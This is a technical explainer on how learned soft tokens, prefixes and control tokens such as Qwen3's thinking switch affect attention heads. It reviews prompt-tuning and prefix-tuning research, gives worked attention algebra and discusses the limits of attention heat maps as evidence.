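# Interpreting learned soft tokens in language models: what attention heads show about how they steer reasoning

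## Soft tokens, control tokens and attention heads

A soft token is a vector, or list of numbers, that researchers train and then place in a language model's input alongside the vectors that stand for words. It need not match any word. One soft token can make a model answer in French or keep its answer between 10 and 50 words, and some written tokens similarly switch long step-by-step reasoning on or off. Researchers can learn very little from the vector itself, which is a few thousand numbers that happened to work in training. To find out how it changes the output, they look inside the model, often at its attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

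### From text to attention heads

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector in a table called the embedding matrix, and the model looks up the vector for each token in the text. The later steps use only vectors and don't check that they came from the table, which is why soft tokens are possible.

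Qwen3 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. First, a set of attention heads adds information from that position and earlier ones. Then an MLP layer, a small feed-forward neural network, transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

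The attention step comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. A head multiplies the residual-stream vector at each position by three trained matrices and so gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at position $i$, it takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to $i$. A large dot product means a good match. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights that are all positive and sum to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

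$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that number. The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that the head at position $i$ gives to position $j$. A final trained matrix maps the output $o_i$ back to the width of the residual stream so that it can be added to the stream.

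A token's attention weight and its contribution to the head's output need separate names because a token can receive most of the weight and still contribute the least. Suppose a head compares its query with a soft token and two ordinary words and gets scores of 2, 0 and 0. The softmax gives the soft token a weight of about 0.79 and each word about 0.11. If the soft token's value vector has length 0.1 and each word's has length 5, the soft token contributes a vector of length 0.08 and each word contributes one of length 0.53.

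An MLP layer processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. If a soft token changes the answer, at least one head must have given weight to its position, unless the change came only from the extra token shifting other tokens by one place. This follows from the architecture, but identifying which heads were involved and what they passed on requires experiments.

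Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values to save memory, complicates any study that treats heads one at a time. *HydraHead* (2026) describes it as the predominant choice in modern large models, and *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls it "all but ubiquitous" in open ones. Each of the 36 layers in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B has 32 heads with their own queries but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. A soft token therefore has the same key and value for all four heads. They can still give it different weights because their queries differ, but a researcher who alters the token's value vector alters it for the whole group.

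### Soft prompts, prefixes and single tokens

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, gave the simplest recipe for training soft tokens. They put $p$ trainable vectors in front of the $n$ vectors of the input text and ran the resulting matrix $[P_e; X_e]$, which has $p + n$ rows, through the model. At each training step, the model processes an example with the vectors in place, and a loss function measures how improbable the model made the correct answer. Working from the output back to the input, backpropagation computes how a small change in each number would change the loss, and gradient descent moves the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers it. Prompt tuning changes only the $p$ vectors and leaves the model frozen, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. The gradient still passes through all the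 frozen layers, so the vectors end up fitted to that particular model. The trained sequence of vectors is called a soft prompt.

The method works well on large models. Lester and colleagues tested it on T5, a Google model family, with a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks. At the largest size, 11 billion parameters, soft prompts matched full fine-tuning with over 20,000 times fewer trained parameters. Most of the smaller models needed more than one vector to do well, but the largest gave strong results with just one. At that size, it also made little difference whether training started from random numbers or from the embeddings of common words or answer labels.

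When training began from answer labels, the finished vectors typically still had those labels as their nearest words. The starting point therefore affects the vector but makes little difference to the score. This should concern anyone who wants to interpret a soft prompt, because quite different vectors can apparently do the same job about equally well, and an account of how one of them works may not hold for another.

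In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) also added positions in front of the text and froze the model, but they learned the keys and values at those positions in every layer. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, these came to about 0.1% of the model's parameters. Training them directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated them from a smaller matrix through an extra network, which they discarded after training. They consider trained input vectors strictly more expressive than a written prompt, which can use only the embeddings of real words, and a prefix in every layer more expressive still.

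An attention head's response to a prefix is weaker evidence about how that head works in normal use than its response to a soft prompt. Soft prompt training sets only the input vectors, and the frozen model then computes their keys and values in every layer with the same matrices it applies to ordinary words. Prefix training sets the keys and values in each layer directly, so they may be ones that no input vector could produce.

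A third option is to train one vector per behaviour and add it to the input when that behaviour is wanted. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) did this for fifteen behaviours that a program can check: five languages, four word-count ranges, three capitalisation styles, and set numbers of sentences. They placed the vector after the user's question and kept the model frozen.

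Their training target is the unusual part. The same frozen model plays two roles. As teacher, it receives the question together with a written instruction such as "Answer in French". As student, it receives the question followed by the steering token and no instruction. Training adjusts the token so that the student's next-token probabilities come close to the teacher's at each step of the answer. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence,

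$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $P$ is the teacher's distribution, $Q$ is the student's and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree exactly. Radevski and colleagues flatten both distributions first, with a temperature of 10, so that the token has to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for unlikely words as well as its top choice. They start each token at the average embedding of the words in its instruction, and they pick at random among ten phrasings of the instruction so that the token does not latch on to one of them.

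The tokens do about as well as the instructions they imitate. Across all fifteen behaviours, tested separately, Qwen3-8B satisfied the constraint 92.0% of the time with a token and 91.7% with an instruction. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 92.7% and 93.2%. Radevski and colleagues then trained another vector solely to join two steering tokens. On pairs that included a behaviour absent from this joining token's training, Qwen3-8B satisfied both constraints 76.9% of the time, compared with 71.8% for two written instructions.

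This makes steering tokens convenient to study, because each one can be compared with a known instruction. But training compares only outputs, so it doesn't require the heads to treat the token as they treat the instruction. The model could produce the same probabilities through different internal computations. None of the fifteen behaviours concerns reasoning, either.

Radevski and colleagues distinguish their method from soft prompting because, they say, soft prompting typically trains parameters in every layer. That is true of prefix-tuning, but Lester and colleagues' method changes only the input, and by their definition a steering token is a soft prompt of length one. The token's position does make a difference, however. In a model that processes text from left to right, a soft token placed before the question cannot attend to it, so the token's keys and values are the same whatever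 the user asks. A token placed after the question can attend to it, so from the second layer on, its keys and values may depend on what the user asked.

### The thinking switch in Qwen3

A written control token stays fixed while training changes the model's weights, the reverse of how a soft token is learned. Developers choose a marker, attach it to many training examples that show the wanted behaviour, and train the model until the marker reliably produces that behaviour. *KAT-V1* (Zhan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a 40-billion-parameter model that learned to reason at length after a "think on" marker and to answer directly after a "think off" marker. The heads in such a model could adapt to the marker during training, whereas the heads that respond to a soft token were already fixed when that token was learned.

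Qwen3 has the best-documented switch of this kind. In thinking mode, the model writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing think tag before answering. A user can turn thinking off by adding a short flag to the message. The software around the model can also turn it off by starting the reply with an empty pair of think tags, as if the reasoning were already over. According to *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the Qwen Team trained the switch into its two flagship models with a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples, and the smaller models learned it by imitating the flagships.

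The effect is large. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, ran three Qwen3 models in both modes on AIME24, the 2024 problems from a hard American mathematics contest for school students. They counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which tend to appear when a model goes back over its work.

| Model | Mode | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Reflection words, all answers |
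|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Think | 61.67% | 11,596 | 13,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | No-think | 20.67% | 4,636 | 762 |
| Qwen3-8B | Think | 63.33% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
| Qwen3-8B | No-think | 24.00% | 4,062 | 184 |
| Qwen3-14B | Think | 67.67% | 11,401 | 11,091 |
| Qwen3-14B | No-think | 29.33% | 3,498 | 295 |

For Qwen3-8B, the switch lowers accuracy by 39 points and shortens the text by almost two thirds. An explanation based on attention heads would have to account for changes like these.

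The no-think switch shortens the reasoning and moves it out of the think tags but does not remove it, so anyone searching for the heads that "turn reasoning off" would be looking for an effect that does not fully occur. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, averaged 1,729 tokens on the same problems, less than half of what Qwen3-8B wrote with thinking off. Wang and colleagues also had another language model judge the no-think answers from all three Qwen3 models on three benchmarks. It found reasoning in the visible text of 92 to 100% of the answers, even though the think tags were empty.

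The answer lengths are also less reliable than the accuracies. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same group, reports 68.00% accuracy and 16,466 tokens for Qwen3-4B with thinking on, against 23.33% and 12,506 tokens with thinking off. The accuracy gap is close to the earlier one, but the no-think answers are nearly three times as long as before, and the think answers are now only about a third longer than the no-think ones. Adhinarta and colleagues also report a wide accuracy gap for Qwen3-8B, 75.6% against 26.9%. Evaluation settings, such as the cap on output length, can change these averages a great deal, so an experiment that uses answer length to show that a head matters needs its own baseline in both modes.

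The effect of the empty tags depends as much on the model's weights as on the tags themselves. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, in no-think mode, to imitate its own predictions in thinking mode, after which the same empty tags had largely lost their effect. Accuracy on AIME24 with the tags in place rose from 26.9% to 57.6% in the best run. Models trained this way often reasoned at length after the empty tags and then wrote a stray closing tag, as if the thinking block had never closed.

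Each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the rest of the answer. Once a thinking-mode answer has opened with "Okay, so I need to solve this", that sentence may make long reasoning more likely, whatever the control token does afterwards. The token could directly affect only the first few words. A head that behaves differently 3,000 tokens into the answer may therefore be responding to the text, with no direct link to the token. The same difficulty applies to soft tokens.

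MLP layers can hold much of the difference between a model's thinking and no-think modes. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang and colleagues built a modified model with two MLP networks in every layer, one for each mode, while both modes shared the same attention heads. The control token selects one set of MLPs for the whole response, and this selection bypasses attention. Compared with a standard model that had the same starting weights and training data, the modified Qwen3-4B cut the average no-think answer on AIME24 from 8,665 tokens to 4,101 and raised no-think accuracy from 35.33% to 44.67%. The experiment doesn't show where an ordinary Qwen3 keeps the difference between its modes, but a study that looks only at heads would miss any part held in the MLP layers.

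### Four claims about heads and tokens

"Attention heads explain what the token does" can mean several things, and papers on the subject do not always keep them apart. It helps to split the statement into four claims, from weakest to strongest:

1. Some heads give weight to the token.
2. The token adds something to the output of those heads.
3. The change in behaviour depends on that addition.
4. The heads account for how the reasoning changed.

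The first claim concerns only $a_{ij}$. Taken literally, it is always true, because the softmax gives every available position a weight above zero. It is informative only if the weight is compared with something, such as the weight that neighbouring positions get or the weight that a random vector of the same length would get in the same place.

The second concerns the product $a_{ij} v_j$, so assessing it requires the value vector $v_j$ as well as the attention weight $a_{ij}$. In the hypothetical example above, a soft token took 79% of a head's attention and contributed almost nothing. It would still have some effect, because it leaves less attention for the words.

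Establishing the third claim requires intervening on the model. For example, a researcher could run Qwen3-8B with thinking off and block the information that certain heads carry from the empty think tags. If the average answer then grows from about 4,000 tokens back towards 11,000, the short answers depended on that information. If the length doesn't change, the heads may have attended heavily to the tags without affecting it, perhaps because later layers didn't use their output or because other heads supplied the same information.

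The fourth claim needs more evidence than a restored answer length. The longer answers might be padding, with accuracy still at 24%. Even if accuracy also recovered, we still wouldn't know what the heads passed on or why it led the model to check its steps or try a second method. Supporting the claim requires tracing how the heads' output, including any processing by the MLP layers, leads to the particular changes in reasoning that the token causes.

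## What a learned token can change in an attention head

In the layer where a head attends to it, a soft token adds its own value vector to the head's output and shrinks the contribution of every other token by the same factor. It therefore cannot change which of the other tokens the head attends to most in that layer. It can do so in later layers, and a published disagreement about learned prefixes depends largely on that difference.

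### Within one layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived the limit from the softmax. Take one head at one position, and let $s_j$ be its score for content position $j$, meaning the scaled dot product of query and key. "Content" covers the user's text and whatever the model has written so far. Without a soft token, the attention weights are $w_j = e^{s_j}/Z$, where $Z = \sum_m e^{s_m}$. Now add a soft token with score $s_0$ and leave the query and the content keys as they were. The denominator gains one term:

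$$a = \frac{e^{s_0}}{Z + e^{s_0}}, \qquad w'_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z + e^{s_0}} = (1-a)\,w_j$$

Here $a$ is the weight that the soft token takes. Every content weight falls by the factor $1-a$, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. Summing the weighted values gives the new output:

$$o' = (1-a)\,o + a\,v_0$$

With several added tokens, $a$ is their total weight and the last term becomes $\sum_k a_k v_k$.

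Suppose a head gives three words weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a soft token is then added that takes 0.5. The words' weights fall to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, which keeps their proportions the same. Suppose also that each value vector is a single number: 10, 0 and −10 for the words, and 20 for the soft token. The soft token then changes the head's output from 5 to 12.5. If another question had given the same words weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the output would have changed from −5 to 7.5. Both outputs move towards 20, and the gap between them halves from 10 to 5. A soft token that takes a lot of weight therefore also makes the head less sensitive to what the user wrote.

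Fine-tuning is less restricted because it can change the matrices that produce queries and keys, and so change which words get more attention than others. Petrov and colleagues also checked the formula on one first-layer head of LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model, with a prefix of length one. After they rescaled the content weights to sum to 1, the attention map matched the one without the prefix. The formula is an identity, so the match was guaranteed as long as its assumptions held, and the check confirms that they hold in a real first layer.

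The restriction can stop a very small model from learning a simple task. Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while training a prefix of length one gave 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that order.

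Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Another one-layer model, with four heads, was trained to sort in ascending order, sort in descending order, add one or add two, with no indication of which task to perform. It chose among them more or less at random. A prefix trained for any one task raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the heads work on all four tasks in parallel, and that the vector added by the prefix pushes the MLP layer towards one of the answers. In support, they plotted the attention output at the last input position, which showed clear clusters by task with a prefix and no such grouping without one.

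The prefix changed the model's behaviour completely but left the relative attention over the input as it was, so a researcher who used attention maps only to see which digits each head preferred would have found no difference.

### Why later layers can redistribute attention

The derivation's assumption that the query and the content keys stay fixed holds only in the first layer, where they come straight from the embeddings. The first layer's output contains some of the soft token's value vector at every position that attended to the token, and the second layer computes its queries and keys from that output.

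Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's output at position $i$ without the soft token, $\mu$ the soft token's value vector and $a_i$ the weight that position $i$ gives it. The second layer receives $x_i = a_i\mu + (1-a_i)t_i$. If $H$ is the matrix that combines the query and key transformations, the new score, before the usual scaling, is

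$$x_i^\top H x_j = a_i a_j\,\mu^\top H\mu + (1-a_i)a_j\,t_i^\top H\mu + a_i(1-a_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j$$

The last term is the old score, scaled down. The third depends on how well $\mu$ matches the content at position $j$, so it can raise one word's score above another's. Suppose two words had scores of 2 and 1, and so weights of 0.73 and 0.27 between them. With every $a_i$ at 0.5, the last term becomes 0.5 for the first word and 0.25 for the second. If $\mu^\top H t_j$ is 0 for the first word and 4 for the second, the third term adds 0 and 1. The other two terms are equal for both words and cancel in the softmax. The second word's total is now higher by 0.75, so its weight rises to 0.68 and the first word's falls to 0.32.

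Each new term still involves the content of at most one position, whereas fine-tuning can change $H$ and therefore how any pair of words interacts. Petrov and colleagues argue that this restriction keeps prefixes weak even in deep models. They trained a 40-layer model on the same four tasks and gave it prefixes of length ten. With these, it reached 93% accuracy on sorting in ascending order and then adding one, which combines two familiar tasks. It reached only 1% on replacing each number with the count of its occurrences, which needs skills that none of the four tasks had taught.

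Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. In a 4-layer model, they applied LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to frozen ones, only to the MLP layers. The model learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%. Neither method changed the query or key matrices, so the prefix can't have failed just because those were frozen. More likely, it failed because it could influence later attention only through a few added vectors, whereas the altered MLPs could transform each position's content.

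A prefix's side effects may also depend on which layers it acts in. In experiments on 500-token prefixes for a Qwen model, *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) traces most of the gain on the trained task to the prefix's later layers and the damage on other tasks to its early ones. It would be unsurprising for early layers to cause wider side effects, since a change there alters the queries and keys of every layer above.

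### The objection from large models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, reject the idea that prefixes perform poorly because they cannot change attention patterns. They trained 32-token prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to label the emotion in Reddit comments. They took the attention weights from the final layer, dropped the prefix positions and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. The heat maps looked very different from those of the original model.

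The rescaling makes this a fair test because it cancels the factor $1-a$. If the final layer's queries and keys had been unchanged, the maps would have matched exactly, so the queries and keys must have changed. The prefix's effect on earlier layers can explain that. Consistent with this, Petrov and colleagues applied the same rescaling in the first layer and saw no change, as the algebra requires.

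The two groups' real disagreement is about why prefixes underperform. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared prefixes with LoRA after training on one example per class. On the emotion task, LLaMA2 scored 5.6% with a prefix and 36.2% with LoRA, while Qwen2.5 scored 21.2% and 26.8%. If a prefix can rearrange attention and still score this low, an inability to rearrange attention is a poor explanation. But Petrov and colleagues' argument about deep models concerns whether a prefix can change attention in the way a task needs, not how much it can change it.

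The heat maps are also weak evidence of how large the changes usually are, since they cover one example from each of two datasets. The paper's numerical measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), covers more text. It compares two sets of internal vectors and equals 1 when their geometry is the same. In layer 18 of Qwen2.5, CKA with the original model was 0.998 after LoRA and 0.824 with a 32-token prefix. Wang, Chen and colleagues treat this as a close approximation of the change in attention patterns. But CKA doesn't isolate attention, because the added term $a\,v_0$ alone would lower it, even if every ratio between content weights stayed the same.

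### How length affects the soft token's share

Wang, Chen and colleagues blame the softmax itself, because prefix and content compete for a total weight of 1. If $p$ soft tokens and $n$ content tokens all had the same score, the soft tokens' share would be

$$a = \frac{p}{p+n}$$

If an attention head weights all tokens equally, 32 soft tokens receive half of its attention when the question is also 32 tokens long. A much longer prefix can leave the question with little effect on the head's output. After the model has written 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the 32 soft tokens receive only about 0.3% of the attention and can have little effect themselves.

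Training can offset this by raising the soft token's score. To hold half the attention weight against $n$ content tokens with equal scores, a single soft token needs a score higher than theirs by $\ln n$, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 9.2 for 10,000. A score learned on short answers may therefore be too low for long ones, which could confine the soft token's direct effect to the start of an answer.

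CKA with the original Qwen2.5 fell from 0.880 to 0.824 to 0.796 as the prefix grew from 16 to 32 to 64 tokens, so longer prefixes disturbed the model more. Wang, Chen and colleagues did not run the same test with increasing lengths of reasoning.

One alternative to an ordinary prefix moves the prefix out of the softmax and adds a separate trained term, so the content keeps its full weight. On a date-understanding task, LLaMA2 scored 71.2% with this method and 21.3% with an ordinary prefix. The new term also replaces the prefix vectors with a more flexible trained matrix, so the improvement may come as much from the matrix as from the content keeping its full weight.

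More soft tokens don't help in proportion to their number. In Li and Liang's original tests, scores rose as the prefix grew to 200 positions for summarisation, but only to 10 for turning tables into text, and then dipped slightly. In theory, ten soft tokens let a head add vectors from a ten-dimensional range, depending on how it splits its attention among them. When Petrov and colleagues examined a ten-token prefix in GPT-2, the split in the first layer was nearly the same for every input, so the ten tokens acted as one fixed vector. In the third layer, attention varied much at only three positions. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* similarly reports that attention to a 500-token soft prompt was concentrated on about twenty tokens.

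### Keys, values and the Cartridges experiment

The soft token adds the term $a\,v_0$, where its key helps set $a$ and $v_0$ is its value vector. *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES* (Diaz, 2025) studied the different roles that keys and values take on during training. A Cartridge is a layerwise prefix trained so that a model can answer questions about a long document without having it in the input. Training starts from the keys and values of real text and minimises the KL divergence from a model that has the document in its input.

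During training, the value vectors often rotated ten times as much as the keys between checkpoints. Diaz then tested whether the small changes in the keys mattered. He took a Cartridge trained on the medical records of ten fictional patients, kept its values, and replaced its keys with those of a Cartridge trained on different material (a company's annual report for the Llama models and a research paper for Qwen3). The models then answered 200 five-option questions about the patients. Guessing would give about 40 correct answers. The last column is calculated from the totals.

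| Model | Correct, own keys | Correct, swapped keys | Correct both times | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 68 | 34 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 57 | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71 | 57 | 40 | 20 |

Accuracy fell only modestly, and the overlap was larger than expected by chance for all three models. Diaz concludes that keys act as stable routers, which direct attention and can be shared between tasks, while values carry the compressed content.

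The swap changed more answers than the totals show. Llama 3.1 8B lost 42 of its 76 correct answers and gained 34 others. Some of these changes are probably due to guessing, since scores were low to begin with, but the swapped Cartridge was clearly not equivalent to the original.

The two Cartridges had also started from the same text, a Wikipedia article on gradients, and training had barely changed their keys, so Diaz was swapping one set of keys for a very similar set. The experiment shows that the changes training made to the keys had limited importance, but it doesn't show that any reasonable keys would work. Starting from random vectors worked poorly, which Diaz attributes to training then having to learn the routing as well as the content.

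Diaz presents the stable keys as support for Petrov and colleagues' theory. The keys are compatible with the theory, but the ratios between content weights within a layer would stay fixed no matter how far the soft tokens' keys had moved.

The keys and values of a soft token in the input cannot vary independently, because they all come from one trained vector. Two learned tokens with similar keys could still look alike on an attention map while adding quite different values to the head's output.

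### Placement and routes

A soft prompt placed before the question is a special case of a layerwise prefix. Causal masking stops each position from attending to later ones, so the soft tokens' keys and values are the same for every question. One could compute them once and store them as a prefix without changing the outputs. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) describes prompt tuning as prefix-tuning restricted to keys and values that the frozen model can produce from input vectors. The equivalence fails in a model without the mask, such as the encoder of T5, on which Lester and colleagues first tested soft prompts. There the soft tokens attend to the question, so their keys and values change with it.

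Any limit on what a prefix can do therefore also applies to a soft prompt of the same length placed before the question. Prefixes can do some things that these soft prompts can't, and Li and Liang found that performance dropped significantly when they trained only the input vectors.

A soft token before the question can influence the answer by two routes. Answer positions can attend to it directly. They can also attend to question positions, whose keys and values change from the second layer on because those positions attended to the soft token. The answer could therefore depend heavily on a soft token even if answer positions give it almost no attention weight. Masking attention from answer positions to the soft prompt can separate the two routes.

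A token placed after the question leaves the question's keys and values unchanged in every layer, because no position in the question can attend to it. The token can act only through later positions, which include any formatting tokens before the answer and the answer itself. It can still redistribute those positions' attention over the question, because it alters their queries from the second layer on. The steering tokens of Radevski and colleagues have this restriction because they follow the user's question.

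A soft token placed after the question can attend to it. Petrov and colleagues exclude this case from their claim that a learned token pushes a head's output in a constant direction, because the direction can now vary with the question. They leave open whether this makes soft tokens after the question more capable overall. A layerwise prefix in the same position can't adapt to the question, because its keys and values are fixed in advance. Li and Liang's prefix performed worse between the input and the output than in front of the input.

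### What a soft prompt cannot make a frozen model do

No general theorem limits soft prompts to small effects. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single soft token, set to the right numbers, produces any chosen sequence of $N$ words. The transformer reads the sequence out of the token as if from a lookup table. In *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) later argued that some pretrained models can be prompted into almost any behaviour. By contrast, *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) restates an earlier theorem about certain one-layer, one-head transformers. For each of them, there are two input-output pairs that no prompt of any length can satisfy together. The limits depend on the frozen weights, so the useful question is what soft prompts can do in models trained in the ordinary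 way.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks, including a one-layer transformer, to predict coin flips, a task where the ideal behaviour can be calculated. Each sequence came from a new coin whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best estimate of the chance that the next flip is heads is therefore $(h+1)/(n+2)$, and the trained networks come close to it.

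Genewein and colleagues first tried to adapt the transformer to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt made of real flips acts as evidence about the coin, but six flips are too few, because one head in six gives a prediction of 0.25 and no heads gives 0.125. They tried every six-flip prompt, and none was optimal. A prompt of six trained soft tokens was optimal, and it kept working well beyond the 50 flips used in training.

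The next test used a mixture of coins, half of which land heads 20% of the time and half 80%. After six heads and four tails, the best estimate of the probability of heads on the next flip is 0.76, because the coin is almost certainly an 80% one. The pretrained model predicts about 0.58. Soft prompts improved the predictions but never reached the optimum, even with 25 tokens, while full fine-tuning and LoRA both did.

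The theory treats a prompt as evidence. Its first limit is that evidence narrows the model's belief around one kind of coin, whereas the mixture requires belief split between two kinds, with everything between them ruled out. The second limit is that no amount of evidence can point the model to the right answer on tasks that need behaviour unlike anything in training. The theory covers only prompts made of real tokens. Soft tokens are inputs that the model never saw in training, but the experiment showed that the first limit applies to them too.

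Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for a transformer with random weights. With these prompts, the untrained network came close to optimal prediction on both the mixture and the original random coins, though its predictions got worse quickly after the first 50 flips. This result counts against the idea that soft prompts only bring out skills the model already has. A soft prompt can evidently use computations that happen to exist in a network, whether or not training put them there.

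All of these models are tiny, and both groups say it is unclear how far the limits extend to large ones. A large model has seen so much text that it is hard to name a task that is truly new to it. Long reasoning isn't new to Qwen3, which produces it whenever thinking is on. A soft token that made the model reason for longer would be selecting a familiar behaviour, so neither limit that Genewein and colleagues describe would prevent it.

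## What an attention heat map measures

An attention heat map is a grid of coloured cells, where a darker cell usually means a larger attention weight. Researchers often present one as their first evidence about how a soft token or control token works. The map depends on choices the researcher makes before plotting, and on where attention tends to collect in any text, with or without a special token.

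### From weights to colours

A single head's map of a text with $n$ tokens is an $n \times n$ grid. Row $i$ contains the weights $a_{ij}$ that the head gives to each position $j$ when computing its output at position $i$. A soft token's column therefore shows how strongly other positions attend to it, and its row shows which positions it attends to.

Qwen3-8B has 32 heads in each of its 36 layers, so it produces 1,152 of these grids for every text. A researcher has to combine them to get a single picture. Another layout gives each head one cell and arranges the cells by layer, which is useful for finding heads that differ between two conditions.

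The choice of rows to average over can hide an effect. Suppose a head gives a soft token a weight of 0.2 for the first 100 tokens of an answer and 0.001 for the next 9,900. The mean over the whole answer is about 0.003, which would look blank on most colour scales, although the soft token received a fifth of the head's attention over the first 100 tokens. Averaging over examples has a similar problem, because position 40 may hold a number in one question and a comma in another. Averaging over examples makes most sense for positions that every input shares, such as the soft tokens themselves or the fixed words of a template.

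Heads can be combined by taking the mean or the maximum, and the two can suggest opposite conclusions. Here are invented weights for four heads:

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft token | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Comma | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

If a heat map shows the mean attention across heads, the comma gets more attention than the soft token, but if it shows the maximum, the soft token gets more than twice as much as the comma. The mean describes the typical head, so it can hide a single specialised head. The maximum shows whether any head attends to a token, but it can make a token look important even if only one of the 1,152 heads attends to it.

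In *Token Factory*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) plotted both kinds of map for a YouTube recommendation model. A trained network turns each video in a user's watch history into one soft token, replacing the several text tokens used in an older format. On the map of maxima, every soft token received visible attention, while nearly half the text tokens were blank. On the map of means, attention was spread across the soft tokens but concentrated on a few of the text tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses the soft tokens more effectively. However, the text format divides each video's attention among about nine tokens, so each one appears paler. It would have been fairer to compare the total weight for each video.

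### "Okay" and the line break in Qwen3

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Think*, averaged attention over all layers and heads to study Qwen3's thinking switch. They started Qwen3-8B's reply in five ways, let the model continue, and averaged the attention from later tokens to each token of the opening. They also measured accuracy on mathematics problems (MATH500 and three years of AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and counted how often the model wrote "wait".

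| Start of the reply | Opening token with most attention | MATH500 accuracy | "Wait" count on MATH500 | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty think tags, line break (no-think) | Line break | 83.2% | 2,082 | 21.3% | 37.5% |
| Opening think tag, "Okay" (think) | "Okay" | 94.6% | 81,367 | 71.6% | 60.9% |
| Empty think tags, line break, "Okay" | "Okay" | 92.3% | 33,724 | 55.3% | 47.3% |
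| "Okay" with no think tags | "Okay" | 94.1% | 80,272 | 72.7% | 59.3% |
| Invented "reason" tag, "Okay" | "Okay" | 94.0% | 81,075 | 72.7% | 56.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that "Okay" triggers reasoning and that the line break after the closing think tag suppresses it. The accuracies are better evidence for this than the heat map. Adding "Okay" after the empty think tags raised AIME accuracy by 34 points. With "Okay" added, the model did about as well on the mathematics problems without think tags as with them.

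The Mid-Think format combines the two triggers. It consists of empty think tags, a line break, the invented tag and "Okay". On MATH500, Qwen3-8B scored 92.3% with this format and wrote 2,753 tokens on average, about half as many as in thinking mode. The choice of first word matters. Replacing "Okay" with "We" reduced accuracy to 82.2% and length to 1,104 tokens, close to the no-think figures of 83.2% and 1,013.

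The right trigger word seems to depend on the training data. DASD-4B-Thinking, a model whose reasoning normally begins with "We need", gave most attention to "We". With "We" as the trigger, it scored 88.8% in the combined format, compared with 82.4% without thinking and 90.8% with thinking.

To quantify the heat map, Yang and colleagues divided the attention on the trigger by the average attention on the other prompt tokens. The ratio was 3.18 for "Okay" in thinking mode and 5.27 for the line break in no-think mode. In the Mid-Think format, it was 2.10 for "Okay" and 3.08 for the line break. These ratios can correspond to small shares of attention. In a 100-token prompt, a ratio of 3.18 would mean that "Okay" drew about 3% of the attention going to the prompt.

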